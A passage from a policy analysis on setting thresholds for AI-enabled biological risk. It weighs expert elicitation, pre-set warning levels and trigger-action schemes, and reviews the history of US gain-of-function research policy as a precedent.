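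Eliciting expert estimates also takes a lot of work. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues recruited nine cybersecurity experts. One ransomware scenario had ten uncertain quantities and five levels of capability, so each expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates and then reconsider them in the second round. The process takes weeks or months, while companies now release new models every few months.

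*Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores using language models as the panellists, which would be cheaper. It tests them mainly on cybersecurity, where their estimates can be checked against answers from published benchmarks. Biology has no such answers for the stages that matter most, so good results in cybersecurity would be weak evidence that the method works in biology. A regulator would also be relying on AI systems to estimate how dangerous AI systems are, which would be hard to defend to a sceptical public.

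Panels of human experts also lack known answers to check their judgements against. Anterola and colleagues point out that elicitation can make experts' opinions more precise and attach ranges to them. But as with any biological forecast, even decades without an attack would barely show which panel was right.

Organisers can test the panel on questions that will soon have answers, such as how many trained biologists will complete a task in the next laboratory trial, and give more weight to the experts who do well. An expert who repeatedly misjudges what people can do in a laboratory deserves less trust when estimating what attackers can do there.

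Experts also need earlier data to calibrate their judgements. Jackson and colleagues report from a workshop of 22 specialists that people struggle to give informed estimates without it. They also warn that as AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will be harder to find out what people achieve without AI, and that recruiting volunteers for uplift studies may become the only way to do so. This is a good reason to run the expensive trials soon.

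### Warning levels set before the results

A company can decide in advance how it will react to partial evidence, even without a complete model of an attack. It could set several warning levels below its main threshold and attach a modest response to each.

Warning levels would counter the bias towards finding that a model is below an upper threshold, because each would cover one obstacle rather than the whole route to a weapon. A company could base them on measurements such as how long a task takes with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct the model.

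Take Anthropic's protocol trial, in which people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures out of 18. The company could have announced levels like these invented ones beforehand:

| Average critical failures | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | An outside group repeats the trial |
| Below 3 | Only vetted users get help with the riskiest biology tasks |
| Below 1.8 | The company treats the model as over the threshold unless it can show publicly why not |

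Mythos Preview, with 4.3 failures, would have come close to the first level. People would have had to decide whether that was close enough to justify a second opinion, but not whether it was dangerous.

Differences in values also matter less when a response is cheap, and more as responses become more expensive. People who would accept very different levels of risk might all pay for a repeat trial, even if they would never agree on when to withhold a model.

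The main weakness is that with groups as small as those in Anthropic's trials, chance could easily push a model past a level or keep it below one. A company that disliked a result might also run the trial again and report whichever result it preferred, so the rule would have to fix the number of participants and count every trial. Somebody would still have to choose the levels, and people would have more to disagree about with three levels than with one.

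### Triggers paired with actions

Panjabi used a trigger agreed in advance when bird flu broke out in Cambodia in 2023, and he wants the same approach for AI and biology. His October 2026 article lists three things he is watching for and the measure each should set off.

| Observable trigger | Agreed action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to get past experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Independent evaluators test models for dangerous abilities before release |
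| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Biological design tools carry watermarks and tracing |
| AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers screen more widely |

Panjabi chose signs that it is becoming easier to turn knowledge into laboratory work, and Anterola and colleagues want their threshold to focus on the same step. The list does not include an AI system answering a dangerous question. People could agree that each event on the list would justify its paired response without estimating the probability of an attack or the number of deaths.

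However, the triggers are much vaguer than the 2023 trigger of sustained transmission between people. "Substantially reduced" is vague in the same way as "significant" in the companies' thresholds. One official could argue that the 2025 laboratory trial already met the first trigger because beginners with AI did better at growing cells, while another could reply that almost nobody completed the core tasks.

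In the second pair, the action has to come before the trigger, because investigators may not be able to tell that AI generated a sequence unless the design tool has already watermarked it. Wider screening also has to start before its trigger, since writing the rules and building the systems takes years. Some AI companies want it without waiting for a trigger. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that in June the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Triggers work best for responses that can begin within days, such as restricting who can use a model.

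The if-then scheme that Luhachack and colleagues built on the National Academies' work calls for an evaluation after a trigger occurs and before officials act. For example, if AI agents become able to turn a general biological goal into a series of computer and laboratory tasks, officials would first find out whether the agents only suggest ideas or can also order materials and control instruments. If the agents can do more than suggest ideas, the suggested controls include human approval before they act outside the computer, and logs that nobody can alter without being detected.

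The extra step makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the first response is an investigation. It also lets officials treat an agent that writes literature reviews differently from one connected to a laboratory. Luhachack and colleagues also include a trigger for a beneficial capability: if AI greatly shortens the time from detecting a pathogen to finding a possible treatment, governments should check that the improvement is real and then prepare partnerships for using it in an emergency.

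However, officials could still argue about how to respond after the evaluation, which a trigger like the Cambodian one avoids. Someone would also have to fund evaluations indefinitely.

### What happened with gain-of-function research

Biologists and governments have had a very similar argument before, about gain-of-function research, meaning here experiments that may make a pathogen more dangerous, usually to understand how it might evolve. The argument became public in 2011, after two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the US government paused funding for selected experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS while it studied the risks and benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research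 with Pathogens* (2025), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, identifying projects it thought the pause covered.

The two best-known published estimates of the risk from gain-of-function research differ by a factor of more than three million. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis that the NIH commissioned, sets out both. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory did such work. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, calculated that an infection in his own laboratory would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. Fouchier's estimate also concerns a less serious event than a pandemic.

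Both sides started from the same records of laboratory infections. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier noted that none of those infections involved a virus, then multiplied the remaining risk by the effect of each protection in his laboratory.

| Protection | How much Fouchier thought it reduced the risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment and training | 10 times | His assumption |
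| Vaccinating staff | About 3 times | Studies of flu vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs after a possible exposure | 5 times | Studies of treatment |
| Infected staff giving off less virus | 100 times | An assumption drawn from studies |
| Quarantine | 100 times | Far fewer contacts |
| A virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 times | His assumption |

Together these reduce the risk by a factor of almost three million. None of the steps is absurd, but multiplying them assumes that the protections fail independently. Antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Fouchier thought an exposure was unlikely to go unnoticed, but if one in a hundred did, those two protections would together be about six times less effective than the table implies. An expert panel multiplying the probabilities of the stages of a biological attack could easily make the same mistake, and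 either overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Daniel Rozell, who studies science policy, told Undark that people often don't appreciate how many assumptions such analyses contain. Lipsitch and Fouchier had both published their steps, so it was at least easy to see where they disagreed.

The government then paid for a large independent assessment by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the result implied a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident with this research in the United States would cause a pandemic. The top of that range is still 50 times the bottom, but the earlier estimates were much further apart.

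The benefits were harder to quantify than the risks. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* explains that an analyst can list the events that lead from an accident to a pandemic and use accident records to estimate how likely each is. Nobody can do the same for discoveries. Gryphon's managing director said there was too little data to quantify the benefits, so the government had a rough figure for the risks but only a description of the benefits. Selgelid argued that even complete figures might not have settled whether the research was acceptable, because people would still have to decide how to weigh the benefits against the risks. He proposed placing each study on an ethical spectrum, with no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable.

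Officials still needed a threshold because they had to decide whether to fund each grant. A 2017 framework allowed paused funding to resume after a special review for experiments expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. Only the Department of Health and Human Services set up such a review. People then argued over which experiments the definition covered. In one disputed study, researchers had combined parts of several bat coronaviruses. Critics said the study should have fallen under the pause and the later review. Others replied that the work hadn't made the virus more transmissible, because both the original and the modified virus could infect human cells. The NIH decided that neither the pause nor the review applied.

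A broader policy, from which Pannu and colleagues took their list of AI capabilities, followed in 2024 but never took full effect. In May 2025, the month it was due to start, an executive order called for a replacement within months. Reason (2025) reported that September that the deadlines had passed without a replacement.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July 2026. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment. It bars federal funding for research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has "a substantial risk" of doing so, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. Research that "could potentially" lead to such an outcome may go ahead if an independent body recommends it. *New Government-wide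 Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move away from a limited list of pathogens towards the consequences of the research.

The policy is less clear and more subjective than ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness office, suggests on a web page of the same title, which introduces it as "a single, clear standard" in place of "subjective policies". Whether a project is banned or only reviewed depends on the line between "substantial risk" and "could potentially", and the policy gives no number for either. Officials are also instructed in a footnote to weigh the benefit of possible medical treatments against the harm, so deciding what counts as dangerous involves a value judgement.

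The policy does provide better oversight than the AI companies' frameworks. Scientists classify their own projects, as AI companies do with their models, but the independent body can audit up to a quarter of the projects declared harmless each year. Scientists who fail to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years. The body must also report on its recommendations every year, and a few years of published decisions could give "substantial" a fairly definite meaning even without an agreed number.

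These arrangements are not operating yet. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance, and the suspension of funding that began in 2025 continues until they have issued it and the review system is in place. The rules also apply mainly to people who receive federal money. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that private organisations do a quarter of the research on human pathogens in the United States.

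The policy generally does not prohibit purely computational work, even if that work designs new forms of biological agents. It covers a design only when somebody proposes to make the agent. The government therefore refuses to fund certain experiments but has no rule for an AI model that could plan them, though a White House office will convene a group to monitor AI and biology.

Over fifteen years, successive US policies have listed similar outcomes, and the government has accepted that researchers should not be the only judges of their own riskiest work. There is still no agreed figure for the risk or way of weighing the benefits. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026) reports experts' fears that the new restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Defenders of the ferret studies made a similar argument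 in 2012.

The United States stopped and restarted this funding without agreement among scientists, which suggests that governments need not wait for it. But officials rewrote the rules in 2017, 2024 and 2026, and research institutions that had prepared for the 2024 version had to start again. An AI threshold that rests only on the current government's judgement could change just as often.

### The inputs that are still open

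Each proposal leaves some questions to researchers and others to whoever has the authority to decide them. In the table, a threshold is stricter if a less capable model would cross it.

| Open input | Empirical or normative | Who could supply it | What would change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift at the hardest stages | Empirical | Trials on harmless tasks with novices and trained biologists, and expert panels where no trial is possible | A large gain for trained biologists would justify a stricter threshold, and a precise finding of little gain a looser one |
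| A test that covers the whole chain | Empirical, though companies must also accept it | Government institutes and the European consortium | Good results on such a test would replace exam scores as the reason to act |
| Whether people who pass one stage tend to pass the next | Empirical | Trials in which the same people attempt several stages | A strong link would mean that separate tests understate the risk, and justify a stricter threshold |
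| Number of attempts | Empirical | Intelligence agencies, and companies that monitor misuse | Twice as many attempts would halve the added chance of success that a given tolerance allows |
| Deaths from a successful attack | Empirical | Epidemiologists | A higher toll would justify a stricter threshold |
| How well safeguards work | Empirical | Outside testers who try to break them | Weak filters would call for stronger protection at the same capability |
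| What safeguards cost research | Empirical, until someone weighs the losses against lives | Scientists, drug developers and companies' records of false alarms | Cheaper vetting would justify requiring it sooner |
| The baseline | Normative | A legislature or standards body | A fixed year would catch more models than a baseline that moves with the technology |
| How much added risk is tolerable | Normative | A legislature, advised by a panel that includes people who bear the risk | Halving the tolerance would halve the added chance of success allowed |
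| How to treat doubt | Normative | The same legislature | Using the middle of the simulations instead of the 90th percentile would clear the model that worried the second panel |
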